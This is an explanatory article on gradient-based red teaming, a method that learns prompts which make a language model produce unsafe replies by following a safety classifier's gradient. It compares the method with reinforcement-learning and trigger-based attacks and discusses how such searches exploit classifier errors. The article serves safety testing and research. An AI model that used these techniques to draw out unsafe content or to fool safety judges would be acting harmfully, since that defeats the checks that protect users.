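# Gradient-Based Red Teaming (GBRT): learning prompts that elicit unsafe responses from a safety classifier's gradient

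## The problem GBRT addresses and the setting in which it was tested

Gradient-based red teaming (GBRT), introduced in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024), is a method for finding prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. A safety classifier (a model that rates text as safe or unsafe) scores the language model's response, and GBRT then calculates how to change the prompt so that the next response scores as less safe. The paper appeared on arXiv in January 2024 and in the proceedings of EACL, the conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics, that March. It lists Wichers and Beirami at Google Research and Denison at Anthropic, with a note that Denison did the work while at Google Research.

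Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, so that developers can measure or repair the faults. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary and a blue team defended. The paper compares using a benchmark to running existing software tests, and red teaming to discovering a new bug and writing a test for it.

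Developers use the resulting prompts to test whether a model is safe enough to release and as data for safety training, which can only discourage unsafe responses that some prompt has drawn out. Both uses require varied prompts, because many rewordings of one successful prompt expose only one fault.

### The limits of red teaming by hand

People can write such prompts at some scale. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to provoke chatbots and collected 38,961 attacks. Roughly 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Workers were paid per completed set of conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a template. They asked for an insulting term for a particular group, starting with a particular letter, then changed the group and the letter.

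That dataset misses some kinds of attack. No worker asked for a malicious program, even though the models had seen Python code in training. Anthropic staff found in informal tests that a model would turn abusive when asked to play a malevolent character, but the released data has no attacks of this kind either. Ganguli and colleagues describe the space of possible harms as unknown and unbounded, and say that manual red teaming at scale is expensive and possibly slow.

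*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) still describes manual red teaming as expensive, hard to reproduce and difficult to scale across model versions. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) treats automation as a complement to human red teamers, whom it credits with creativity and with writing inputs that real users are likely to type.

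### Tokens, gradients and safety classifiers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one to come next, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training.

Training sets a model's weights using gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast a score rises or falls when one adjustable number changes slightly. Backpropagation computes these slopes by working backwards from the score through each layer of the model. The adjustable numbers are usually the weights, but backpropagation can also compute slopes for the input while the weights are frozen, or held constant. GBRT uses these input slopes to adjust the prompt without changing the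 model.

GBRT requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and so to its gradients, which a service that returns only text does not provide. It also has to handle the discreteness of text. A gradient gives the direction in which to adjust a number slightly, but a token such as "cat" can only be replaced with a different token. GBRT therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable approximation to drawing one item at random from a list of probabilities.

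The score comes from the safety classifier. In the standard method, described in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), people label utterances as safe or unsafe and a pretrained model learns to predict the label. These labels can be unreliable because people disagree about what is unsafe. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers re-rate a sample of 1,000 attacks for success, agreement on a five-point scale reached a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure. A classifier trained on such judgements learns a blend of differing opinions, and "unsafe" in the GBRT results means that a classifier's score passed a threshold.

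### Earlier ways of searching for prompts

Xu and colleagues also built the Bot Adversarial Dialogue dataset (BAD), the collection of human prompts that Wichers and colleagues compare with GBRT. Crowdworkers talked to a chatbot for 14 turns, trying to goad it into unsafe replies, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other annotators then checked the labels. The dataset contains 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 utterances. About 40% of the utterances were labeled offensive, and a third of those came from the bots.

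For their comparison, Wichers and colleagues used only the opening turn of each BAD dialogue, to match the single prompts that GBRT produces. They took the first 200 toxic openings from the training portion, choosing toxic ones because these provoke toxic responses more often. This makes BAD a fairly weak stand-in for human red teaming, because its writers had 14 turns to work with and were targeting other chatbots.

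Reinforcement learning can automate the writing of prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write questions for a target chatbot and a classifier to score the replies. In what this text calls RL red teaming, the score serves as a reward, and training makes the question-writing model more likely to produce the kind of question that drew an offensive reply. The model gets only this one number from each attempt. The number doesn't show which word of the question mattered or which other word would have worked better, so the model has to find out by trial and error.

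RL red teaming, as Perez and colleagues describe it, does not require white-box access or gradients through the target or the classifier. Against a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (weights), half a million questions from a model not trained for the task drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. The most aggressive version of RL red teaming got above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Perez and colleagues limit this repetition with a penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. A stronger penalty leads to more varied questions but fewer offensive replies. Wichers and colleagues reimplemented the method as their main baseline and report that GBRT outperforms it.

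Other work did use gradients, mostly to reach a result chosen beforehand. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings of tokens that push a model towards a particular output when placed in front of any input. Their search starts from a filler such as "the the the", uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement token would help, swaps in the best candidates and repeats.

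When the model under attack is a classifier, the target is a wrong label. For a model that writes text, the natural target would be the set of all racist outputs, but Wallace and colleagues call this "infeasible to optimize over" and instead used thirty racist statements they had written by hand. The resulting triggers made the language model GPT-2 produce racist text. However, the triggers were gibberish, and Perez and colleagues object that such strings are unrepresentative of anything a user would type.

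GBRT's closest technical predecessor is GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). GBDA keeps a table of numbers with a row for each position in the text and a column for each vocabulary entry. It turns each row into probabilities, draws samples using the Gumbel-softmax, and adjusts the whole table by gradient descent rather than swapping tokens one at a time. GBRT represents its prompts in much the same way.

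GBRT and GBDA have different purposes. In GBDA, Guo and colleagues alter an existing text so that a text classifier mislabels it, while keeping its meaning close to the original. In one test, they reduced a news-topic classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. Wichers and colleagues describe GBDA as a way to make a model output a certain phrase, which fits a later adaptation better than the original method. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) uses an adapted GBDA as a baseline in the search for prompts that GPT-2 completes with a given toxic comment. The adapted method succeeded less than 1% of the time when the comment was three tokens long.

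Searching for a fixed text requires somebody to write that text first. Unsafe responses range from slurs to medical misinformation, and some are unsafe only in context, such as "I agree" after a racist remark. Wichers and colleagues argue that safety is too nuanced for predetermined rules. GBRT therefore looks for prompts whose responses a classifier scores as unsafe, as RL red teaming does, but it finds them by following the gradient, as GBDA does.

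GBRT fills a somewhat narrower gap than the paper suggests. Jones and colleagues had already searched for harmless-looking prompts with toxic completions without fixing the completion in advance. Their score added up a toxicity value for each token, which catches swear words but misses most toxicity that depends on the whole sentence. They used this crude score because, when they put a neural toxicity classifier into the objective, the search returned text that the classifier wrongly rated as toxic. GBRT also optimises against a neural classifier, so the choice of judge for its finished prompts matters a good deal.

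### Models, judges and the success rate

All the GBRT experiments use LaMDA, a family of Google dialogue models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) pretrained the models to predict the next token on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text, over 90% of it in English, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The same model generates responses and, after fine-tuning on crowdworkers' labels, filters out the unsafe ones.

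Wichers and colleagues use the 2-billion-parameter LaMDA both as the target model, whose responses GBRT tries to make unsafe, and as the training classifier, whose score GBRT lowers while it learns a prompt. The calculation needs fixed lengths, so in the main experiments a prompt has 6 tokens and the search uses the first 4 tokens of the response.

For the test, each method supplies 200 prompts. Methods that learn a prompt directly run 200 times with different random seeds, while methods that train a model to write prompts train it once and draw 200 samples. The target model then answers each prompt with 15 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token, so a given prompt always gets the same response. The search took only the first 4 response tokens into account.

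The evaluation classifier is an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA model trained on crowdworkers' safety ratings, with validation accuracy above 90%. A response counts as unsafe if the classifier gives it an unsafe score above 0.9, which is a strict cut-off. Because the classifier works best in English, Wichers and colleagues translate responses in other languages before scoring them. They also count one typographic antisemitic slur as unsafe because the classifier does not detect it.

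The success rate is the share of a method's prompts that are unique and draw a response judged unsafe:

success rate = (number of unique prompts whose response is judged unsafe) / 200

A method that repeats one successful prompt gets credit for it only once. With 200 prompts and a success rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/200), which is at most about 3.5 percentage points.

The paper gives this rate under two scores from the evaluation classifier. The response-only score, f(y), replaces the real prompt with a stock one. The prompt-and-response score, f(x,y), includes the real prompt as context, so it can catch a response that looks harmless alone, such as "I agree" after a racist remark. However, an offensive prompt can also cause the classifier to rate a harmless response as unsafe.

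A high score from the evaluation classifier is weaker evidence than the use of a separate classifier suggests. Wichers and colleagues added it because a search may overfit to the classifier it trains against, and a larger, separately trained model is a real check on that. But it belongs to the same family as the target and the training classifier, so the larger LaMDA may well misclassify the same text as the small one. The accuracy figure does not rule this out, because it is an average over validation data, whereas GBRT searches for inputs that push a classifier towards "unsafe", including inputs on which the classifier is wrong.

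That leaves the Perspective API, a public service that scores comments for toxicity, as the only classifier from outside the LaMDA family. Google also developed Perspective, through its Jigsaw project and Counter Abuse Technology team, according to the vendor profile *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*. Perspective scores only the response, and Wichers and colleagues set its threshold at 0.5 because it is harder to trigger than the safety classifier. Perez and colleagues had found classifiers that ignore the dialogue history to be inaccurate on chatbot replies; Perspective, for example, would pass the bare "I agree". Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to rerun this check. The paper's human ratings cannot replace it, because the two co-authors who did the rating scored the prompts,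 not the responses.

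## How a safety score is turned into changes to the prompt

GBRT learns a prompt by repeating a training step many times. In each step, the target model responds to the current prompt, and the training classifier gives the response a safety score. GBRT then backpropagates from the score to the prompt and uses the gradient to change the prompt slightly. The target model and the training classifier stay frozen throughout.

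### One training step

The prompt begins as a table of probabilities like GBDA's, which Wichers and colleagues call x. The table has a row for each position and a column for each token, so 6 positions and LaMDA's vocabulary give roughly 192,000 numbers. Every row starts with the same probability for each token. The code that Google Research (2024) released stores unrestricted scores, known as logits, and converts each row to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. Training can then change a score by any amount without producing a negative probability.

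GBRT samples from each row of x using the Gumbel-softmax, G. The result is the soft prompt, x̃ = G(x), in which each position has a weight for every token in the vocabulary, and these weights add up to 1. At one position, "cat" might have a weight of 0.9 and "dog" 0.06, with the remaining 0.04 spread over all the other tokens.

A language model normally looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. A soft prompt has no single token at each position, so GBRT uses a weighted average of token embeddings, such as 0.9 times the embedding for "cat", plus 0.06 times the one for "dog", and so on. If one token has all the weight, the average is that token's embedding, and the model's computation is the same as for ordinary text.

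From these embeddings the target model computes probabilities for the first token of the response. GBRT applies the Gumbel-softmax again to get a soft response token, feeds its averaged embedding back into the model, and computes the next one:

ỹₜ = G(p_token(x̃, ỹ₁, …, ỹₜ₋₁))

Here p_token is a single decoding step of the model and ỹₜ is the soft token at position t. Four of these steps produce the soft response, ỹ. Wichers and colleagues took differentiable decoding from Zichao Yang and colleagues, who used it in 2018 to change the style of a text.

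The training classifier takes the soft prompt and the soft response and outputs the probability that the response is safe. That probability is the loss, the quantity that training lowers:

L = p_safe(x̃, ỹ)

Backpropagation then works back from L through the classifier, the four decoding steps and the averaged embeddings to the table x. By the chain rule, the slope for x is a product of the slopes along the way:

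∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂ỹ · ∂ỹ/∂x̃ + ∂L/∂x̃) · ∂x̃/∂x

The product ∂L/∂ỹ · ∂ỹ/∂x̃ measures how the prompt affects the score through the response. The term ∂L/∂x̃ measures the prompt's direct effect on the score. The classifier also takes the prompt as context, so changing the prompt can lower the score even if the response stays the same, and the search sometimes lowers the score this way.

This gives one slope for each of the 192,000 numbers in the table. The released code passes the slopes to Adam, a standard optimiser, which adjusts the table to lower L and scales each number's change by the recent size of its slopes. Every run starts from the same uniform table, so different runs reach different prompts because of the random noise inside G.

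### Why ordinary sampling blocks the gradient

Without the Gumbel-softmax, this calculation would fail at two steps, when the prompt's tokens are sampled from the table and when the model samples each token of its response.

Suppose a row gives "cat" a probability of 0.50 and the random draw lands on "cat". If the probability rises to 0.51 and the random numbers stay the same, the draw still lands on "cat", so the response and score don't change and the slope is zero. At some other probability the draw would switch to a different token and the score would jump, and the slope is undefined at that point. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, likewise note that the derivative of argmax, the operation that picks the largest item in a list, is zero except where the choice changes, where it is undefined.

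Denamganaï and Subr (2026), in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, find the same two obstacles in frozen language models generally. They identify the embedding lookup as the input-side obstacle, because a token's number in the vocabulary is only a label and a gradient with respect to a label has no meaning.

The response is easier to handle when the goal is to find a prompt that produces a given text. The method can feed that text into the model as though the model had written it, and measure the probability the model assigns to each token. GBRT has no target text, so it has to let the model generate a response and make that generation differentiable.

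### The Gumbel-softmax

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison and colleagues arrived at this approximation independently. It starts from an exact way of drawing a token at random. For each token i with probability πᵢ, this method adds a random number gᵢ = −log(−log u) to log πᵢ, where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each token. It then picks the token with the largest total, which selects each token i with probability exactly πᵢ.

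The advantage of this method is that all the chance sits in the noise g. Once the noise is fixed, the rest is ordinary arithmetic on the probabilities, apart from the final step of picking the largest total. The Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a softmax:

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how evenly the weight is spread. For a vocabulary of three tokens, one draw works out as follows:

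| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability π | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Noise g | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| log π + g | −0.593 | −0.004 | −1.909 |
| Weight at τ = 100 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.330 |
| Weight at τ = 1 | 0.326 | 0.587 | 0.087 |
| Weight at τ = 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.000 |

Token B gets the most weight in this draw because its noise happened to be large. Over many draws, token A would get the most weight half the time, at any temperature.

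The weights now respond to small changes in the logits. The slope of a token's weight with respect to its own logit is y(1 − y)/τ, which for token B is 0.24 at τ = 1 but only 0.03 at τ = 0.1. At low temperatures the gradient varies a lot from draw to draw, because most draws give a slope near zero while an occasional near-tie gives a very large one, up to 2.5 at τ = 0.1. High temperatures give steadier gradients, but for a blend of tokens that no user could type. Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero.

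### From soft to hard samples

Plain GBRT lowers the prompt's temperature from 100 to 0.001 during training. It keeps the prompt soft for the first 72% of training, then switches to hard samples. In the forward pass, the token with the most weight gets a weight of 1 and every other token gets 0, so the model processes whole tokens. The backward pass uses the gradients of the soft version. Jang and colleagues call this the straight-through version of the estimator.

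Response tokens follow a different schedule. They are soft for only the first 31% of training, and their temperature rises from 12 to 40. Once the samples are hard, the temperature only smooths the gradients. It doesn't affect which token is chosen, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change which one is largest.

These settings imply heavy blurring early on. Suppose the model assigns one response token nearly half a billion times the probability of any other, a lead of 20 in logits. At a temperature of 12 and with a vocabulary of 32,000, that token would receive about 0.02% of the weight, ignoring noise. The prompt's temperature falls linearly and is still about 28 when the prompt turns hard. Wichers and colleagues write that the Gumbel-softmax usually concentrates most of the weight on one token, but that can hardly be true of the early response tokens under plain GBRT's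 settings.

The schedule's settings came from a hyperparameter search, and the GBRT paper does not explain them. Perhaps the soft phase gives a rough direction and the hard phase settles on particular tokens, but the paper reports no experiment that separates their effects. The tuned schedule also differs between versions of the method. In the version whose classifier scores only the response, the prompt stays soft and the response stays hard throughout training.

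When training ends, GBRT drops the noise and takes the most likely token in each row. The finished prompt is a fixed opening word followed by these tokens. The opening word is needed because the first token has to follow a space for the prompt to be valid.

### One model for the answer and the rating

The same LaMDA model writes the response and rates it. Each fine-tuning example consisted of a context, a marker, a response, another marker and a rating, which was 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. The model learned to predict the rating like any other token, so the probability it gives to "0" in that position is used as p_safe.

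GBRT saves computation by using the same model to generate the response and rate it. In a single forward pass, it decodes the four response tokens, appends the marker that precedes a rating, and reads the probability of "0". A separate classifier would have to process the prompt and response again from the beginning.

Having one model also means having one vocabulary. A soft token is a list of weights over a particular vocabulary, so a classifier with a different vocabulary cannot use it directly. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. They passed a judge model's score back through soft responses to a language model's parameters, to find which parameters matter most for safety. To connect the two models, they built a matrix that matches identical tokens in the two vocabularies. A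 token with no exact counterpart gets a row or column of zeros, so its share of the weight is lost.

Their results are some independent evidence that such a gradient carries usable information. When they added noise to the 1% of weights that their measure ranked highest in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the success rate of attacks on one benchmark rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. With four other ranking methods, the rate reached at most 37.6%, and adding noise to a random 1% of weights made almost no difference. But the ranking also depends on how much the weights vary, so the gradient does not explain the whole increase. Qi and colleagues also follow the gradient to the weights, and a gradient that can rank weights might still be a poor guide to choosing words.

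Wichers and colleagues fix the lengths because they lay out the whole calculation before it runs. Ordinary generation stops when the model produces an end-of-text token, but a soft token may be 3% end-of-text, which gives no clear point to stop. Every extra response token also adds another pass through the model for the gradient to travel back through.

The loss covers only the opening of a response, so Wichers and colleagues expect GBRT to miss unsafe content that appears only in longer answers. They suggest replacing the classifier with a prefix scorer, a model that estimates how safe a whole response will be from its opening, but they did not try it.

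### The gradient compared with learning from scores alone

RL red teaming also follows a gradient, but it estimates that gradient without differentiating the target model or the classifier. The basic form is known as REINFORCE, or the score-function estimator. If p(z) is the probability of writing prompt z and f(z) is the score of the response it draws, then

∇E[f(z)] = E[f(z) · ∇log p(z)]

This update makes each prompt more probable by an amount proportional to its score. It requires only the score and the prompt writer's probabilities. Maddison and colleagues point out that the scoring function f need not be differentiable or even continuous, so the score could come from a fixed rule, a person or a commercial service. GBRT, by contrast, requires the weights of both the target and the classifier, and a differentiable path from one to the other.

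GBRT gets far more information from each attempt than REINFORCE does. REINFORCE has only a single score, so it makes all six tokens of a successful prompt more probable, including any that did not contribute to the success. GBRT's gradient has a separate slope for each token in each position, even for tokens that received little weight in the draw. Each slope estimates the effect of slightly increasing a token's weight, which can differ from the effect of putting the whole token into the prompt.

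Using the Gumbel-softmax gradient instead of REINFORCE reduces variance but introduces bias. Variance is the scatter between estimates, and bias is the error that remains however many estimates one averages. REINFORCE is unbiased but has high variance, which Jang and colleagues say grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the sample. Subtracting a typical score from each result reduces this variance. The Gumbel-softmax gradient is biased because it is computed for blended tokens, while the finished prompt contains whole ones. The released code reduces the variance further by drawing several sets of noise at each step and averaging the losses, but this does not reduce the bias.

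The benefit of lower variance depends on the task. Jang and colleagues compared the estimators on predicting the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half, using a network with 20 random choices among 10 options each. The Gumbel-softmax reached a negative log-likelihood of 59.0, compared with 73.1 for the score-function estimator (lower is better). Maddison and colleagues used a stronger baseline, a refined score-only method called VIMCO, and each approach did better in some of the comparisons. Both experiments are very different from choosing 6 tokens from 32,000 and passing them through a language model, so the theory gives a reason to expect GBRT to learn faster per attempt, but we can't tell how much faster.

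The estimator can also be chosen separately from the goal. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, optimise a judge's verdict on the response, as GBRT does, but estimate the gradient with REINFORCE.

### Access, and the gap between soft and discrete prompts

GBRT needs white-box access, so only developers testing their own models and people working with open weights can use it. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user with the weights could run it, but note that such a user could just fine-tune the model to produce harmful content. The classifier must also be differentiable, so human raters and fixed rules can't be used in the training loop, though they can still judge the finished prompts.

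Repeating the experiments requires a trained language model that can both answer a prompt and predict a safety rating. Google Research released the code without one, so the code starts from random weights and its output is meaningless until the user trains a model.

A more basic difficulty is that GBRT uses soft prompts for much of its training, but the result has to be text. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that the Gumbel-softmax does not push the underlying probabilities towards a single token. At a low temperature, each sample is close to a single token, but the probabilities it was drawn from may still be spread over several tokens.

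Taking the likeliest token in each row can then produce a combination that rarely came up in training. For example, if "New York" and "Los Angeles" both work as prompts, but "New" is slightly more likely in one row and "Angeles" in the next, GBRT returns "New Angeles". This can happen because the table holds a separate set of probabilities for each position and does not record which tokens belong together.

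The same string can often be split into tokens in more than one way, so when a user types out a learned prompt, the model may receive different tokens from the ones GBRT chose. The released code has an option to convert the finished prompt to text and back to tokens before testing it, which exposes such cases.

None of this inflates GBRT's reported success rate, because Wichers and colleagues test the finished prompts as ordinary tokens with ordinary decoding. A prompt that works only in its soft form counts as a failure. The gap between soft and ordinary tokens does make the search less efficient, and a better way of relaxing the tokens might find more prompts for the same effort.

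Geisler and colleagues offer a hint of this. They tried GBRT's annealing scheme when tuning GBDA, which succeeded on 40% of prompts within 60 seconds, compared with 87% for their own relaxation. That result does not measure GBRT itself, because in their task the attacker writes the opening of the desired response in advance, so the attack uses no safety classifier and does not need to pass gradients through soft decoding. They also tuned GBDA with a second family of settings but report only one figure for GBDA, so it is unclear whether GBRT's schedule produced the 40%.

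## Three variants and the faults they were meant to fix

Plain GBRT sometimes lowers the safety score while the response stays harmless, and most of its prompts are strings nobody would type. Wichers and colleagues built GBRT-ResponseOnly so that a prompt could lower the score only through the response. They built GBRT-RealismLoss and GBRT-Finetune to make the prompts more natural.

### Prompts that fool the classifier

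Plain GBRT's success rate depends heavily on which classifier judges the responses. When the prompt and response are scored together, the rate is 0.71 with the training classifier and 0.33 with the evaluation classifier. It falls to 0.12 when the evaluation classifier scores the response alone. Some of the responses contain only HTML codes for blank spaces, which the training classifier rated as unsafe and the evaluation classifier rated as safe.

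Because the training classifier reads the prompt as context, plain GBRT can lower the score just by making the prompt more offensive. GBRT-ResponseOnly removes this direct effect. The target model still answers the learned prompt, but the classifier receives the fixed word "Hi" in its place, because it always needs some prompt. The loss becomes L = p_safe(ỹ), and the gradient loses one of its two terms:

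∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂ỹ · ∂ỹ/∂x̃ · ∂x̃/∂x

This requires a second run of LaMDA in each training step, because the model no longer responds to and rates the same text. The classifier also can't detect responses that are unsafe only in context.

ResponseOnly reverses the gap between the classifiers, with a prompt-and-response success rate of 0.24 by the training classifier and 0.42 by the evaluation classifier. Wichers and colleagues conclude that it overfits the least, but the comparison doesn't quite show that, because the 0.24 comes from scores that include the real prompt, and ResponseOnly never trained against such scores. The paper gives no response-only rate for the training classifier. The evaluation classifier's response-only rate is better evidence, rising from 0.12 for plain GBRT to 0.57 for ResponseOnly.

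Perspective, the classifier from outside the LaMDA family, shows a much smaller improvement, from 0.14 to 0.21. The reason may be that the classifiers define unsafe content differently. Many of ResponseOnly's prompts and responses concern politics, and the LaMDA classifier counts opinions about political parties as unsafe, while Perspective measures toxicity. Or the two LaMDA classifiers may share an error. Hiding the prompt from the classifier also achieves less when the target model repeats it, as in several sample responses, because the prompt's words then reach the classifier anyway.

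The paper mentions an untested alternative, which is to show the classifier the real prompt but stop the gradient from flowing back through that input. The classifier could then judge a reply such as "I agree" in context, and training would not directly reward making the prompt more offensive.

Attack methods that don't use a classifier's gradient also exploit its errors. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a prompt-writing model with a form of reinforcement learning that favours variety, using a hate-speech classifier's score as the reward. The model learned to write prompts that the chat model Llama-2-7b-chat refused but the classifier scored as toxic. In four printed examples, the classifier scored the refused requests between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama-Guard, a classifier built to judge conversations with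 language models, scored them 0.02 or less.

Two other reinforcement learning methods had the same problem, and switching the reward to Llama-Guard reduced it. But Lee and colleagues also used Llama-Guard to evaluate the attacks, so any safe responses it wrongly flagged as unsafe would have counted as successes.

Adding a second classifier does not reliably fix the problem either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that four open models gave to five kinds of attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four automated judges did only slightly better than chance. On some topics the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

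In that study, the judge JailJudge scored 0.64 at separating harmful from harmless responses when the attack did not use a judge during its search, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.48 when a version of the attack optimised a judge's verdict. These results cover only one judge and one target model. The study also understates how well judges would perform in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. However, GBRT's successes are also responses that a classifier has flagged, so they may be similarly unreliable.

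### Making the prompts more natural

Log perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. Plain GBRT's prompts score 11.18, which, if the logarithms are natural, means a typical probability of about 1 in 72,000 per token. That is worse than the 10.4 LaMDA would score if it gave every token in its vocabulary of roughly 32,000 the same probability.

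GBRT-RealismLoss adds a second term to the loss:

L = p_safe(x̃, ỹ) − λ · σ(x) · x′

Here σ(x) is the prompt's table after the softmax, and x′ holds the log probabilities that a pretrained language model assigns to each token, given the prompt tokens before it. The product multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1.9 during training, so the search begins with no pressure towards natural text.

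Wichers and colleagues describe this term as a penalty on the divergence between the prompt's probabilities and the language model's. Guo and colleagues, who used the same term in GBDA, call it a cross-entropy, which is more accurate. Suppose the language model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two penalties then favour different rows in the prompt's table:

| Row in the prompt's table | Divergence | Cross-entropy |
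|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A divergence penalty is lowest when the row matches the language model's probabilities, whereas the cross-entropy is lowest when the row puts all its probability on the model's most likely token. The cross-entropy therefore also pushes the search toward a single token in each position. The Gumbel-softmax alone doesn't do this, and a row spread over several tokens may not work once it is converted to ordinary text. The paper does not test how much this side effect helped.

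RealismLoss reduced log perplexity to 7.94, a probability of about 1 in 2,800 per token, though its prompts still contain repeated words and words run together. It also raised the success rate from 0.33 to 0.86 with the prompt as context, and from 0.12 to 0.62 without it. The 0.86, which comes from a separate classifier, is close to the training classifier's 0.94.

Wichers and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to greater diversity. But the success rate penalises only exact repeats, and plain GBRT scored 0.71 with the training classifier, so at least 142 of its 200 prompts were unique. Repetition can't explain most of the increase. Perhaps the realism term keeps the search closer to ordinary text, where the classifiers make fewer errors. The two methods also differ in their temperature schedules and, as explained below, their vocabularies, so the comparison does not isolate the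 effect of the realism term.

GBRT-Finetune replaces the table with a pretrained language model that writes the prompts. This prompt model receives a fixed instruction, "What would you ask an LM to make it say something unsafe?", and its token probabilities take the place of the table's rows. Backpropagation continues past the prompt into the prompt model and adjusts its weights, θ. An L2 penalty, which grows with the square of the change in each weight, keeps them close to their pretrained values, θ₀:

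L = p_safe(x̃, ỹ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The prompt model generates each token based on the ones before it, but the gradient does not pass back through these steps. The gradient therefore includes a token's direct effect on the target's response but not its effect on the rest of the prompt. If a different second token would have led to a better third token, the gradient doesn't reflect that.

Finetune takes much less time per prompt because it trains once, in about 20 minutes, and can then generate any number of prompts. The methods that learn a table take 3 to 5 minutes for every prompt, or 10 to 17 hours for 200 prompts if run one after another. These times exclude the search for good settings, which took roughly 500 to 1,000 trials per method.

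### Coherence and toxicity

Two of the paper's co-authors rated 50 prompts from each automated method, in shuffled order, on scales from 1 to 5. The table shows their average ratings alongside the automatic measures. Self-BLEU measures the overlap in wording between prompts, and the automatic toxicity score comes from Perspective.

| Method | Log perplexity | Self-BLEU | Toxicity (0–1) | Rated coherence | Rated toxicity |
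|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GBRT | 11.18 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 3.16 |
| ResponseOnly | 11.28 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 1.85 |
| RealismLoss | 7.94 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.29 | 4.13 |
| Finetune | 6.94 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 2.89 | 4.54 |
| RL red teaming | 4.77 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| BAD | 4.56 | 0.01 | 0.52 | – | – |

The automated methods rank in the same order of coherence by log perplexity and by human ratings. RealismLoss and Finetune improve on plain GBRT, but Finetune's score of 2.89 is closer to plain GBRT's 1.73 than to RL red teaming's perfect score.

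The raters' scores correlate at 0.78 for coherence and 0.73 for toxicity. Some of that agreement probably comes from obvious differences between the methods' prompts, since anyone would rate a plain English question as more coherent than a string of unrelated words. Shuffling also does little to prevent bias, because a rater who helped build the methods can probably recognise them by style.

Both of the more coherent variants produce more toxic prompts than plain GBRT. This makes their successes less informative, because developers learn more when a harmless question elicits a slur than when a toxic prompt does. It also makes the prompt-and-response score less reliable. ResponseOnly's prompts are the least toxic of the gradient-based ones, as expected, since its training no longer directly rewards offensive prompts.

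Finetune's automatic toxicity score may be too high because its prompts are all in German. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that Perspective scored German tweets a median of 0.085 higher than their English translations, with a larger difference for tweets with high scores. But the co-authors also rated Finetune's prompts the most toxic, so this bias can't explain the whole result.

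### Variety of wording and variety of faults

Self-BLEU compares each prompt with every other and counts the words and short word sequences they share. Wichers and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of diversity. They suggest that Finetune and RL red teaming score worse than most methods because each draws all its prompts from one trained model.

Later work confirms that a trained attacker's attacks can become less varied in this way. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and measured the distance in meaning between its attacks on the same goal. After 24 updates, the distance had fallen to about 0.62 of its starting level in each of three runs, while the success rate had risen.

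Separate runs can still produce similar prompts. Plain GBRT starts a new search for each prompt, but its self-BLEU is the same as Finetune's. All ten of its sample prompts end in the same fragment of web-page code, so independent searches against one classifier can find the same weakness.

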